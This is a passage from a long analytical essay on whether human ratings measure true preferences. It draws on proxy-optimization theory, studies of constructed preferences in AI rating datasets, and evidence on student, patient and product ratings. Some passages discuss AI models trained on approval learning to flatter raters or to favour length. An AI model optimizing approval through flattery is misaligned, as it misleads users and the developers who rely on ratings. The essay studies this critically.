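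Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that automated systems add their own bias to these. Her subject is social media, where recommendation systems learn from clicks, views and time spent. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than reflective judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system scored on how well it predicts behaviour will therefore learn those reactions best. The paper draws on existing studies and reports no new experiment. Choosing between two answers also takes more deliberation than clicking, so the argument applies better to thumbs-up buttons than to contractors who work through written instructions.

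Raters can also share an error that has no consistent direction. Lerman describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists in a list ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that did well early became more visible and attracted more downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but popularity varied widely between identical versions of the experiment, and a song's quality was a poor guide to how it would do. Listeners within one version shared errors because they could see which songs others had downloaded, but these errors would largely cancel out across many versions. Developers can prevent errors of this kind by having raters work separately, but this doesn't remove a bias that each rater already has, such as a liking for flattery.

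### What exactly goes wrong

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks a simplified measure can damage a person's values as well as their decisions. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes people whose values are rich and hard to put into words. They enter a setting that offers them a simple version of those values, usually a number, and let it take over their thinking. For example, a man buys a step counter because he wants to be healthy and ends up caring about steps. The woman with the page target would be a case of value capture if she came to feel that 40 pages of the thriller made for a better day than 20 pages of the history. The Millions' author came close to this, writing of the year's books, "I was immersed in reaching a goal."

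Value capture makes it hard to detect a bad measure by asking people about it, because someone whose values have narrowed to fit the measure will report that all is well. It can presumably happen to developers too, if a team that set out to build a helpful assistant comes to think its job is to raise the approval score.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in a philosophy journal, Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it unclear what. Every proxy leaves something out, and people reasonably use proxies because the real thing is too complicated to measure. Since leaving something out can't fully explain the problem, Neth asks under what conditions maximising a proxy produces bad results.

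He starts from a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the world has features such as how happy people are and how much beauty there is. True value depends on all of these features, while the proxy depends on only some. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing the proxy drives every feature it omits to its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, one could raise the proxy further by taking resources from that feature.

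This sounds disastrous, but whether it is depends on the starting point. In Neth's example there are two features, x and y, and true value is simply x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources allow any combination for which

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so that each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best attainable combination has both at about 3.3, for a total of 6.6. Suppose that the proxy counts only x. Maximising it leads to an x of about 4.25 and a y of zero, for a total of 4.25. Somebody who began with 3 of each, a total of 6, ends up worse off. Somebody who began with 2 of each, a total of 4, ends up slightly better off, even though the proxy has wiped out everything it didn't count.

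Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered a mathematical condition under which maximising the proxy becomes harmful, and Neth raises two problems with it. The condition guarantees harm only if the features the proxy omits can fall far enough, and they may not be able to. It also excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies clearly fail in those cases too. Neth proposes two simpler conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, holds when the best attainable state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy must then miss that state. The second, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any attainable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than doing nothing.

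For the woman with the history, Actual Balance depends on what she did before she had a target. If she used to read the history every evening, a year of thrillers is a loss by her own standard. If she used to watch television, the thrillers may be a gain, and the target has helped her even though it never got her to read the history. Ratings may work similarly. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so training on approval could improve it a great deal and had little to damage. An assistant that is already accurate and frank has more to lose from further training on the same signal.

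Neth acknowledges that the result describes only the long run, when somebody has pushed the proxy to its maximum, and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. The model also fits some rating errors better than others. The missing rent is an omitted feature in the strict sense, because a rater who doesn't notice it can't respond to it. A rater does respond to flattery, but values it too highly. Neth mentions proxies that give the right features the wrong weights, but sets them aside as a different kind.

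### Whether the reader simply wanted lighter books

A sceptic can reply that the woman presumably wanted the thriller, since she chose it every evening for months. On this view, she only thought she ought to enjoy the history, and the target gave her an excuse to stop pretending. Economists commonly infer what people want from what they choose, and they would need a reason to do otherwise here.

One reason is that she made those choices while trying to meet a target. She could drop the target and see what she picks up. If she returns to the history, the target was distorting her choices, and if she carries on with thrillers, the sceptic has a point. The essay in The Millions offers some evidence of this kind. Its writer had never expected to pick a book because it was short, but she started doing so just after a long one put her behind schedule. For 2020 she gave up the number and resolved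 to spend the whole summer on a long novel if she felt like it. But a resolution made in December, like a documentary ordered for next week, is only a plan, and what she actually read the following summer would be better evidence.

The sceptic is also right that the more serious choice doesn't necessarily show what someone really wants. People order documentaries out of vanity as well as curiosity, and critics of ratings can't equate considered judgement with whatever sounds more improving. If the woman looks back after a year and is glad she read the thrillers, then her considered judgement favours them, and her plan to read history was the mistake. Critics claim that, on reflection, people more often regret the easy choice than the demanding one. The film studies didn't measure regret. The limits that people set on their own social media use come closer to supporting the critics' claim,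 because those people had long experience of the apps and chose to use them less.

Some people may not give a consistent answer when they look back. The woman might be glad of the thrillers after a hard week at work and regret them after dinner with a friend who has finished the history. If her answer depends on who asks and when, it is hard to say what the formula should use as the true worth.

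## The view that there is often no settled want to measure

Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only while answering a question, so the preference depends on how the question is asked. They call this a constructed preference. Defenders and critics of ratings both assume that the rater already wants something for the rating to measure. When a preference is constructed, there is no prior want, so it is partly a mistake to ask whether the rating matches one.

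### Answers without opinions

Between 1956 and 1960, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same Americans three times about politics. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews. Coin tosses would have produced about 10 in 20.

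Suppose that a share s of people have a fixed opinion and the rest toss a coin each time. Half of the coin-tossers will repeat themselves by luck, so the share of people who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

Setting this to 0.65 gives an s of 0.3, so on this simple model only three people in ten had an opinion. The correlation between people's answers to this question was about the same over four years as over two. This fits a mixture of fixed opinions and random answers, whereas if people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation would have been weaker over the longer period. Political scientists call the random answers non-attitudes.

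Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that Converse had blamed the public for the faults of the questions. A vague question can draw different answers from someone whose view hasn't changed, and once Achen corrected for this, people's opinions looked much more stable. This matters for anyone collecting ratings, because averaging several of a person's answers will recover an opinion if Achen is right, but not if the answers reflect non-attitudes, since then there is no opinion to recover.

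In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for non-attitudes in ratings of AI answers. One of their sources was PRISM, a public dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023 from 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries. Participants first said what they wanted from an AI system and how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Most then had about six conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

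Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of scores that the same participant had given to nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The answer was identical in only 65 of the 136, so some of the other differences may reflect the quality of the answers. The researchers examined the 44 cases in which the message, the answer and the model were the same.

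They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes. For example, one person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were constructed preferences, where there was something to judge but more than one reasonable way to judge it. The same person gave a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced at one time and evasive at another. Four cases looked like mistakes in the rating process, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question. The researchers thought the remaining case was a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

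These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only inconsistent scores. They also classified scores by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistent greeting came out as a non-attitude. The greeting scores might instead have varied because PRISM participants scored several answers to the same message, and a plain greeting may seem better next to a broken answer than next to a friendlier one.

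### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people's preferences between two gambles can depend on how the question is asked. In one pair from this line of research, the safer gamble has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the riskier one has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 73% of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble.

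Random error would produce reversals in both directions about equally often, but far fewer people priced the safer gamble higher after choosing the riskier one. A common explanation is that people naming a price focus more on the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money, whereas people choosing between gambles focus more on the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it.

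Scores and choices for AI answers can conflict too. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers individually from 1 to 7 and, separately, say which of two they preferred, with ties allowed. They then worked out which answer the scores favoured. The two methods gave different results in about 59% of 500 comparisons. (The paper's text gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its tables have these figures the other way round.)

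Most of the conflicts were mild. In 45% of comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a preference, which can easily happen on a seven-point scale because two answers often get the same score. The methods favoured opposite answers in only 14% of comparisons. When both produced a preference, they disagreed about a third of the time, compared with the half expected if they were unrelated.

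It is also unclear how much the change of method contributed to the disagreement between scores and choices. Bansal and colleagues measured 62.7% agreement between annotators who answered the same side-by-side question, giving half credit when only one of them called a tie. Under the same rule, scores and choices agreed about 63% of the time (40.6% for full matches plus half of 45%). By this rough comparison, scores agreed with choices about as well as choices agreed with one another.

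The feedback method made more difference when people evaluated whole systems. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. In side-by-side judgements, the choice-trained model's picks won 11.2 percentage points more often than unselected answers, and the score-trained model's picks won 5.3 points more often. When people scored the answers individually, the choice-trained model no longer had a clear advantage, with a gain of 4.3 points compared with 5 for the score-trained model.

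Wording can also affect ratings. In PluriHarms, the other dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used, 100 people scored requests to an AI for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Two of the requests asked in different words how to find weaknesses in an app for security research. About 22% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart, but the individual differences nearly cancelled out, and the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. Averaging did not remove the difference between two other requests, which sought help with pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The one that mentioned ignoring alarms averaged 79.6, while the one that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown averaged 64.7. However, a single researcher judged the reactor requests equivalent, and a rater could reasonably think one sounded more reckless.

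Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points. The 13 points is the gap between the average scores given by the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. The verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. In the paper's appendix, 17 prompts change verdict when the panels contain only the more consistent raters and 11 when they contain only the less consistent ones, but the appendix doesn't show how these counts give 18.6%.

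The measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts. A rater who thinks one question about self-injury is dangerous and another is a sensible request for safety advice will therefore look less consistent than one who gives both 100. The less consistent raters were more lenient on average, and some may have been drawing finer distinctions.

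### Side by side and alone

In a 1996 study by the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee, people imagined buying a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one. People who saw only one offered more for the intact dictionary, an average of $24 compared with $20 for the torn one. Hsee argues that this happened because few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

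Paid annotators usually compare two answers, whereas a user normally reads one. A comparison can make an omission easier to see. If a man with a plan to open a bakery reads a flattering answer and then one that asks about rent, he will probably notice that the first didn't. If he reads only the flattering answer, he can judge its tone more easily than its completeness.

But comparing answers can also exaggerate small differences. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the difference between them will matter later, when they experience only one. An annotator may choose an answer for its slightly tidier layout, even though users who saw only the other answer wouldn't miss it. Developers who combine side-by-side choices with thumbs-up ratings are therefore mixing judgements made with a comparison and judgements made without one.

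### Discomfort felt and remembered

Even when people have experienced both options, their preference can depend on whether they are asked during the experience or afterwards. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. The students also did a longer trial with the other hand, with the same 60 seconds followed by another 30 in which the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more.

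Kahneman and colleagues explained this by suggesting that people remember an unpleasant experience mainly by its worst and last moments, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose discomfort reaches 8 out of 10 after a minute, when the short trial ends, and falls to 6 by the end of the long one. The average of the worst and last moments is then 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, even though the long one involves more discomfort in total.

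The physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern among patients having a colonoscopy, a sometimes painful examination of the bowel. Patients reported their pain every minute and afterwards judged how bad the whole procedure had been. The procedures lasted from a few minutes to about an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as much worse. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman then tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients, published in 2003. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last moments less painful. These patients rated the unpleasantness of the whole experience at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others.

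These people had preferences, but their reports during the experience and their later judgements, though both sincere, favoured different things. This makes considered judgement harder to measure. Most of the students chose more discomfort even after living through both trials, probably because they weren't thinking about how long each had lasted. Similarly, a user might give a high rating to an assistant that wasted an hour before fixing his problem in the last minute. His rating counts as a considered judgement only if he takes the wasted hour into account.

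### Stated priorities and actual scores

If people make up ratings on the spot, their ratings may have little to do with the priorities they stated earlier. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this with 1,396 PRISM participants, who had said in a survey how much they cared about seven qualities before scoring 29,347 answers from 21 models. For each quality, the researchers devised a text proxy, a measure that a computer can calculate from the words of an answer. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words. They also measured five features that the survey hadn't asked about, including length, formatting and the language of refusals.

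The researchers compared answers to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote them and where they appeared on the screen, and found that length was the strongest predictor of scores. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, while an answer one standard deviation more relevant scored 3.7 points higher. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores between answers to the same message. Adding the seven text proxies raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%.

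People who said they cared more about a quality gave hardly any more weight to the text feature used as a proxy for it. Their stated priorities may have had little influence on their scores, but many of the proxies were poor. For example, the count of numbers and capitalised words was barely related to whether people found an answer factual, though they did find longer answers more factual. The researchers therefore used other participants' perceptions of each model instead. People who cared more about a quality did give higher scores to models that others thought strong on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how good each model seemed overall.

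Participants also wrote comments after each conversation. At least 7% asked at some point for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones, though Chen and colleagues detected these requests with simple rules that missed many indirect ones. People who asked for shorter answers more often in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores, and the pattern held when the researchers used only earlier conversations. This would be hard to explain if people made up their tastes anew each time. People can therefore have lasting differences in how much length they want, even though longer answers score higher on average.

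### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the normative argument that preferences would be an inadequate target even if people had stable ones. People base preferences on values and reasons, and a ranking of two answers leaves the reasons out. Some values may also have no common scale. Someone torn between a candid answer and a kind one may be unable to say how much kindness would make up for a given loss of candour, yet a reward model has to give each answer a single number.

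They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. An accountant who reviews the bakery plan should mention the missing rent even if the client won't enjoy hearing about it. We can tell that leaving it out would be bad accountancy without finding out what the client prefers at that moment.

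People's answers about what standards they want may be no more settled than their ratings. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant that the AI should cite sources, others that it should rely on expert opinion, and a few that it should offer unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human an AI should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. Many distinguished between what it should do by default and on request, which a choice between two answers doesn't record.

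The participants wrote only about 40 words each, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the responses as top-of-mind rather than deeply considered. Two people independently coded the values in a sample of the responses and agreed only moderately. A negotiation would at least let people explain what they meant by truthfulness and hear why others disagreed.

### Weak preferences and clear differences

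Defenders of ratings can argue that people's choices may reflect a preference even when they vary. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that someone who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. They object that the Bradley–Terry formula would treat a non-attitude, or a response to irrelevant wording, the same way.

Whether an average of someone's choices means anything depends on which contexts it covers. Suppose a person picks answer A over answer B 90% of the time when A appears first and 60% of the time when it appears second. A developer who shuffles the order will get 75%, and the effect of the order will cancel out. This is reasonable because there is no reason to favour either order. But there is no equally neutral way to combine scores with choices, or judgments of answers seen alone with judgments of answers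 seen in pairs. If A does better under one method and B does better under the other, the developer has to decide which method to trust.

Inconsistent ratings are also weak evidence that a person has no settled preference. Chen and colleagues' main statistical estimate was that people differed in stable ways in how much they rewarded length and several other features. Yet when the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. Simulated raters with stable differences of the estimated size produced similarly low correlations, between 0.006 and 0.044. With only about six conversations per person, ratings from people with stable tastes can therefore look almost random.

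People are also more consistent when the options clearly differ. In experiments like Lichtenstein and Slovic's, the two gambles were worth almost the same, and few people would reverse their preference if one were worth ten times as much. Bansal and colleagues found that scores and choices conflicted mainly on answers annotators saw as close in quality. In PluriHarms, 89% of raters scored two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs within 15 points of each other.

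Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse answers reflect stable preferences. They expect preferences to be less stable on political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice, which they consider most important for AI systems. Their PRISM cases offer little direct support for this, since only four of the 44 concerned questions of value. That number may be low because people presumably repeat greetings to an assistant more often than moral questions.

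A single request can involve both kinds of judgement. The man with the bakery plan might prefer a bold tone one day and a cautious one another, and there may be no fact about which he really wants. But he already wanted the bakery to survive before he asked for advice.

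## Whether ratings of teachers, doctors and products track what people got

Several things that people rate have results researchers can look up, such as whether a teacher's students pass their next course, whether a doctor's patients survive, and whether a washing machine breaks down.

If raters make only random errors, the professors they rate higher should be better on average, and the link between ratings and teaching quality should grow stronger with more raters. If raters share an error, that link can disappear or reverse. If they have no settled opinion, their ratings should change with things that have nothing to do with the professor.

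The usual measure of such a link is a correlation, which runs from −1 (the higher the rating, the worse the result) through 0 (no connection) to 1. If ratings and results both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, then of two professors picked at random, the higher-rated one also gets the better results with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0.2 gives 56%, 0.5 gives 67% and −0.2 gives 44%.

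The results are themselves proxies for what people want. A student who wanted an easy term got one from an undemanding professor, even if he does badly in the next course. But most students would presumably care about the next course if they thought about it, so their later results should reflect their considered judgement more than their mood in the last week of term.

### Professors and the next course

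Nearly all North American colleges ask students to rate their professors, and many use the averages when deciding promotions. These ratings are hard to test because students choose their professors, and professors set and mark their own exams.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, got around this with records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to sections of about 20 in its compulsory courses. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam. Each professor marks one question for all the students, so a lenient professor can't raise just his own students' grades. Every student must then take courses that build on calculus, such as physics and aeronautics. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each professor improved his students' results in calculus and, separately,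 in the later courses.

Students of higher-rated professors tended to do better in calculus (a correlation of 0.36 between the two rankings) but worse in the later courses (−0.31). By the formula above, the higher-rated of two professors had the better calculus results about 62% of the time, but the better later results only about 40% of the time. The professor whose students did worst in later courses came sixth in the ratings. Higher ratings on a question about how much students had learned also went with worse results later.

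The calculus professors had a copy of the exam before their students sat it. Students whose professors had more than three years' experience did worse in calculus than students of newer professors, but better in the later courses. Carrell and West suggest that newer professors may stick closely to what the exam covers, while experienced ones teach more broadly. Students could see that they were doing well in calculus before they knew how they would do in later courses such as aeronautics.

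Carrell and West also mention a less flattering explanation for the later results. Students who got a disappointing grade in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to compensate. In that case, a professor's students could do well in later courses because he had taught calculus badly, and those who gave him low ratings would have been right.

These numbers are also less reliable than they look. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus scores by only about 5% of a standard deviation, and such small differences are hard to measure. When Carrell and West ranked individual professors, they found a correlation of −0.68 between the professors' calculus results and their later results. But the statistical model behind those rankings implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. The −0.31 for ratings depends on the same estimates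 for individual professors. In a 2008 version of the paper, Carrell and West reported that across all subjects, ratings were "poor predictors" of later results, which is a weaker claim than that higher ratings predict worse later results.

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2014) studied a more typical university and also found that more effective teachers received lower ratings. It used data on students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998, whom the university assigned at random to a class for each compulsory course. It measured how effective the teaching was in 230 classes by the students' grades in other compulsory courses, taken at the same time or later. Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective received ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move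 a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students got good grades in the teacher's own course received higher ratings, but students filled in the forms before the exam, so they weren't simply rewarding the teacher for a good mark.

Students might have worked harder after a bad teacher, so Braga and colleagues took earlier grades into account, and their estimates of teachers' effectiveness hardly changed. They also worried that students might have moved unofficially into popular teachers' classes. Leaving out the courses with the most uneven crowding barely changed the size of the effect, though it made the estimates less certain. As at the Air Force Academy, the differences between teachers were modest. Having the best teacher of a course rather than the worst raised students' other grades by 23% of a standard deviation on average. Braga and colleagues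 had put that gap at 43% in an earlier draft, so the figure evidently depends on the method of analysis.

Their explanation is that students rate how the course felt, including the work it took. Making students work through the material helps them later, but weaker students find the effort especially unpleasant. Consistent with this, ratings matched the teacher's measured effectiveness more closely in classes with more students who had scored well on the entrance test.

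Students at Bocconi also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, even though the form asked about the whole course and they completed it before that day's lecture. One would expect this if people partly make up their ratings on the spot. Rain affects everybody in the room, so averaging over the class doesn't remove its effect, but averaging over many classes on different days would.

### Ratings and the final exam

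Universities that defend student ratings usually cite an older kind of study, in which many sections of a course take the same final exam and the researcher checks whether the sections with higher-rated teachers score better. In 1981, Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies, found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam scores, and concluded that students judge teachers fairly well.

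Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, went back to the original studies, added newer ones, and found an average correlation of 0.23 across 97 studies. They think even this is too high. Most of the studies covered ten sections or fewer. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 with five sections and 0.63 with ten, compared with 0.20 with 100. If journals prefer significant results, small studies will tend to get published when luck has inflated their correlations. In 1953, one researcher published two studies of five sections each, with correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. Uttl and colleagues averaged the rating questions in the largest study, which covered 190 sections, and found a correlation of 0.04.

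After Uttl and colleagues corrected for the effect of small studies, the average fell to 0.12. Among the 34 studies that adjusted for students' ability or prior knowledge, the average was 0.16 before the correction and −0.06 after it, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Uttl and colleagues conclude that students don't learn more from higher-rated professors.

That conclusion may be too strong, because a section's exam average is a poor measure of its teacher. In Carrell and West's data, differences between calculus professors contributed about 0.0028 to the variance in scores, on a scale where the total is roughly 1. Chance events affecting a whole section, such as a disruptive student, contributed 0.0255. Differences between individual students contributed 0.70, which falls to 0.035 when one averages a class of 20. The teacher's share of the variance in section averages is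 therefore

0.0028 / (0.0028 + 0.0255 + 0.035) ≈ 0.044

Even a perfect rating of the teacher would correlate with the section average at only √0.044, or about 0.21. If teachers elsewhere differ as little as these did, a correlation of 0.12 is more than half the maximum. The estimate for professors is imprecise, so the true maximum could be a good deal higher, but a weak positive correlation in such studies is compatible with fairly good ratings. A negative correlation is harder to explain this way, because random error brings a correlation closer to zero and could make it negative only by chance.

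### Feeling that one has learned

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing students right after a lesson. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to a lecture or an active class where they worked on problems themselves. Both groups had the same content and handouts, and the lecturers were experienced and highly rated. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less, and both differences were roughly half a standard deviation.

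The researchers think students took the effort of working things out as a sign of poor learning, while a fluent lecture made them feel they understood. In interviews reported by The Hechinger Report, some students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. Students in the study had only short exposure to active classes. Deslauriers and colleagues say that students can discover the value of these classes over a whole term, so ratings collected later might have been more accurate.

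Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues later got a different result with medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (2024). They taught 146 second-year students about high blood pressure one day and heart traces the next. Each student had a lecture on one day and an active session on the other, with the same teacher, slides and cases. In the lectures, the teacher talked through the multiple-choice questions, while in the active sessions, teams of four to six students discussed them first. The students then filled in a survey and took a 12-question test written by people who hadn't seen the lesson materials.

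Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the active sessions and rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations higher, so they were right to feel they had learned more. These students had already done team-based work in their first year, which may have made the effort less off-putting. The active part was also brief, with a minute or two of discussion per question followed by the teacher's explanation.

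However, students in the top half of their year scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher after the active sessions, a difference that could easily be chance, yet they rated their learning 0.48 higher. Nearly all the measured gain went to students in the bottom half, whose ratings rose only slightly more than those of the top half. Students preferred the more effective kind of session, but how strongly they preferred it was a poor guide to how much they had gained.

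Other studies don't settle which result is typical. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This is an association in survey data, and the classes may have differed in other ways. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to run an experiment on themselves or to be told about one. Students who ran the experiment knew more and felt more confident, but they didn't rate the workshop more highly. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire.

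### Satisfied patients

Patients are less able than students to judge what they received. A patient knows whether the doctor listened, but usually can't tell whether the doctor chose the right drug.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, analysed a national survey of almost 52,000 American adults. People reported how often their doctors had listened, explained things, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and scored their care overall from 0 to 10. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter cost 8.8% more to treat than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. Among the roughly 36,000 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher death rate than the least satisfied. These figures are adjusted for age, insurance, reported health and earlier use of medical care, among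 other things.

One interpretation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do them no good, and some of those treatments are harmful. But Fenton and colleagues didn't assign anyone to a satisfying doctor, so the satisfied patients may have been different to begin with. Frail people, for example, are more likely to die, and they also see their doctors often and may come to know and like them.

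Suppose that 10% of 1,000 frail patients die within a few years, compared with 2% of 1,000 healthier patients. Suppose also that 60% of the frail patients and 40% of the healthier ones are highly satisfied, and that satisfaction doesn't affect survival. The highly satisfied group then contains 600 frail and 400 healthier patients, of whom 60 + 8 = 68 die. The less satisfied group contains 400 frail and 600 healthier patients, of whom 40 + 12 = 52 die. The death rate is 31% higher in the highly satisfied group only because more of its patients were frail, an effect epidemiologists call confounding.

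If the researchers could identify the frail patients, they could compare satisfied and dissatisfied patients who were equally frail, and the difference would disappear. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for how healthy patients said they were and how many chronic illnesses they had, and the association remained when they excluded the sickest. But two people who both report heart disease may have very different chances of living another five years. A modest amount of unmeasured illness could account for a 26% difference, and statistical uncertainty alone meant the difference could be anywhere from 5% to 53%.

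Cathal Doyle, Laura Lennox and Derek Bell judged patients' reports much more favourably in a 2013 review of 55 studies. The studies compared patients' experience with measures of safety and effectiveness, such as deaths, infections, readmissions and whether patients took their medicine. They found 429 positive associations and 127 cases of no association, and negative associations were rare.

A count like this treats small and large effects alike and doesn't show how many disappointing results went unpublished. Patients reported some of the outcomes themselves, so a cheerful person could have reported both good care and good health. Many of the studies compared hospitals or practices, whereas Fenton and colleagues compared individuals, so both findings can be true. For example, a well-run hospital may have polite staff and low infection rates because the same managers care about both, while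 its most satisfied patients may still be the frail ones.

Patients can pick up useful clues about things they can't measure, such as a dirty floor that may signal a higher risk of infection. In 2012, Felix Greaves and colleagues found that English hospitals that patients rated as cleaner on a public website tended to have lower rates of some hospital infections, though the link was weak.

Kathryn Martinez and colleagues (2018) compared patients' ratings of doctors with what the doctors prescribed in 8,437 remote consultations in the United States for coughs, sinus trouble and similar infections. About 91% of patients who got an antibiotic gave the doctor five stars, compared with 86% of those who got some other prescription and 73% of those who got none. Viruses cause most such infections, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Some of these patients may have needed the antibiotic,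 and the researchers couldn't assign prescriptions at random. Still, a doctor who wanted higher ratings could reasonably conclude that prescribing something would help.

### Stars for products

Buyers can at least use a product for a while before they rate it. In *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), Bart de Langhe, Philip Fernbach and Donald Lichtenstein compared the average Amazon star ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that buys products and tests them in laboratories. The average correlation within a category was 0.18. The product with more stars had the higher test score in 57% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

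Some of the error was random, because many averages came from only a few ratings. But buyers also shared some errors, giving more stars to expensive products and to brands with a strong image than to others with similar test scores.

A buyer rates one vacuum cleaner, usually after choosing it over the others, while a laboratory tests many side by side. Some qualities also never come up in normal use. Parents can judge how easily a car seat buckles, but they learn how well it protects a child only if they crash.

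The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three replies with the paper. Russell Winer and Peter Fader argued that low correlations were to be expected because buyers and testers care about different things. Robert Kozinets objected to treating ratings as attempts to measure objective quality, since people use them to describe their own varied experiences. If a laboratory gives a toaster a low score for uneven browning and its owner gives it five stars because it fits on the shelf, the owner's rating is not an error.

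De Langhe and colleagues had anticipated some of this by choosing categories where people largely agree on what makes a product better. They also found that test scores predicted resale prices but star ratings didn't, which suggests that the tests measured something buyers care about. Itamar Simonson objected that shoppers also read the reviews themselves and look elsewhere, so the fair comparison is with how they chose before online reviews existed, when they relied more on advertising and brand names. De Langhe's study shows that shoppers trust the average rating more than its accuracy deserves, but not that they would do better to ignore reviews.

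### New Coke

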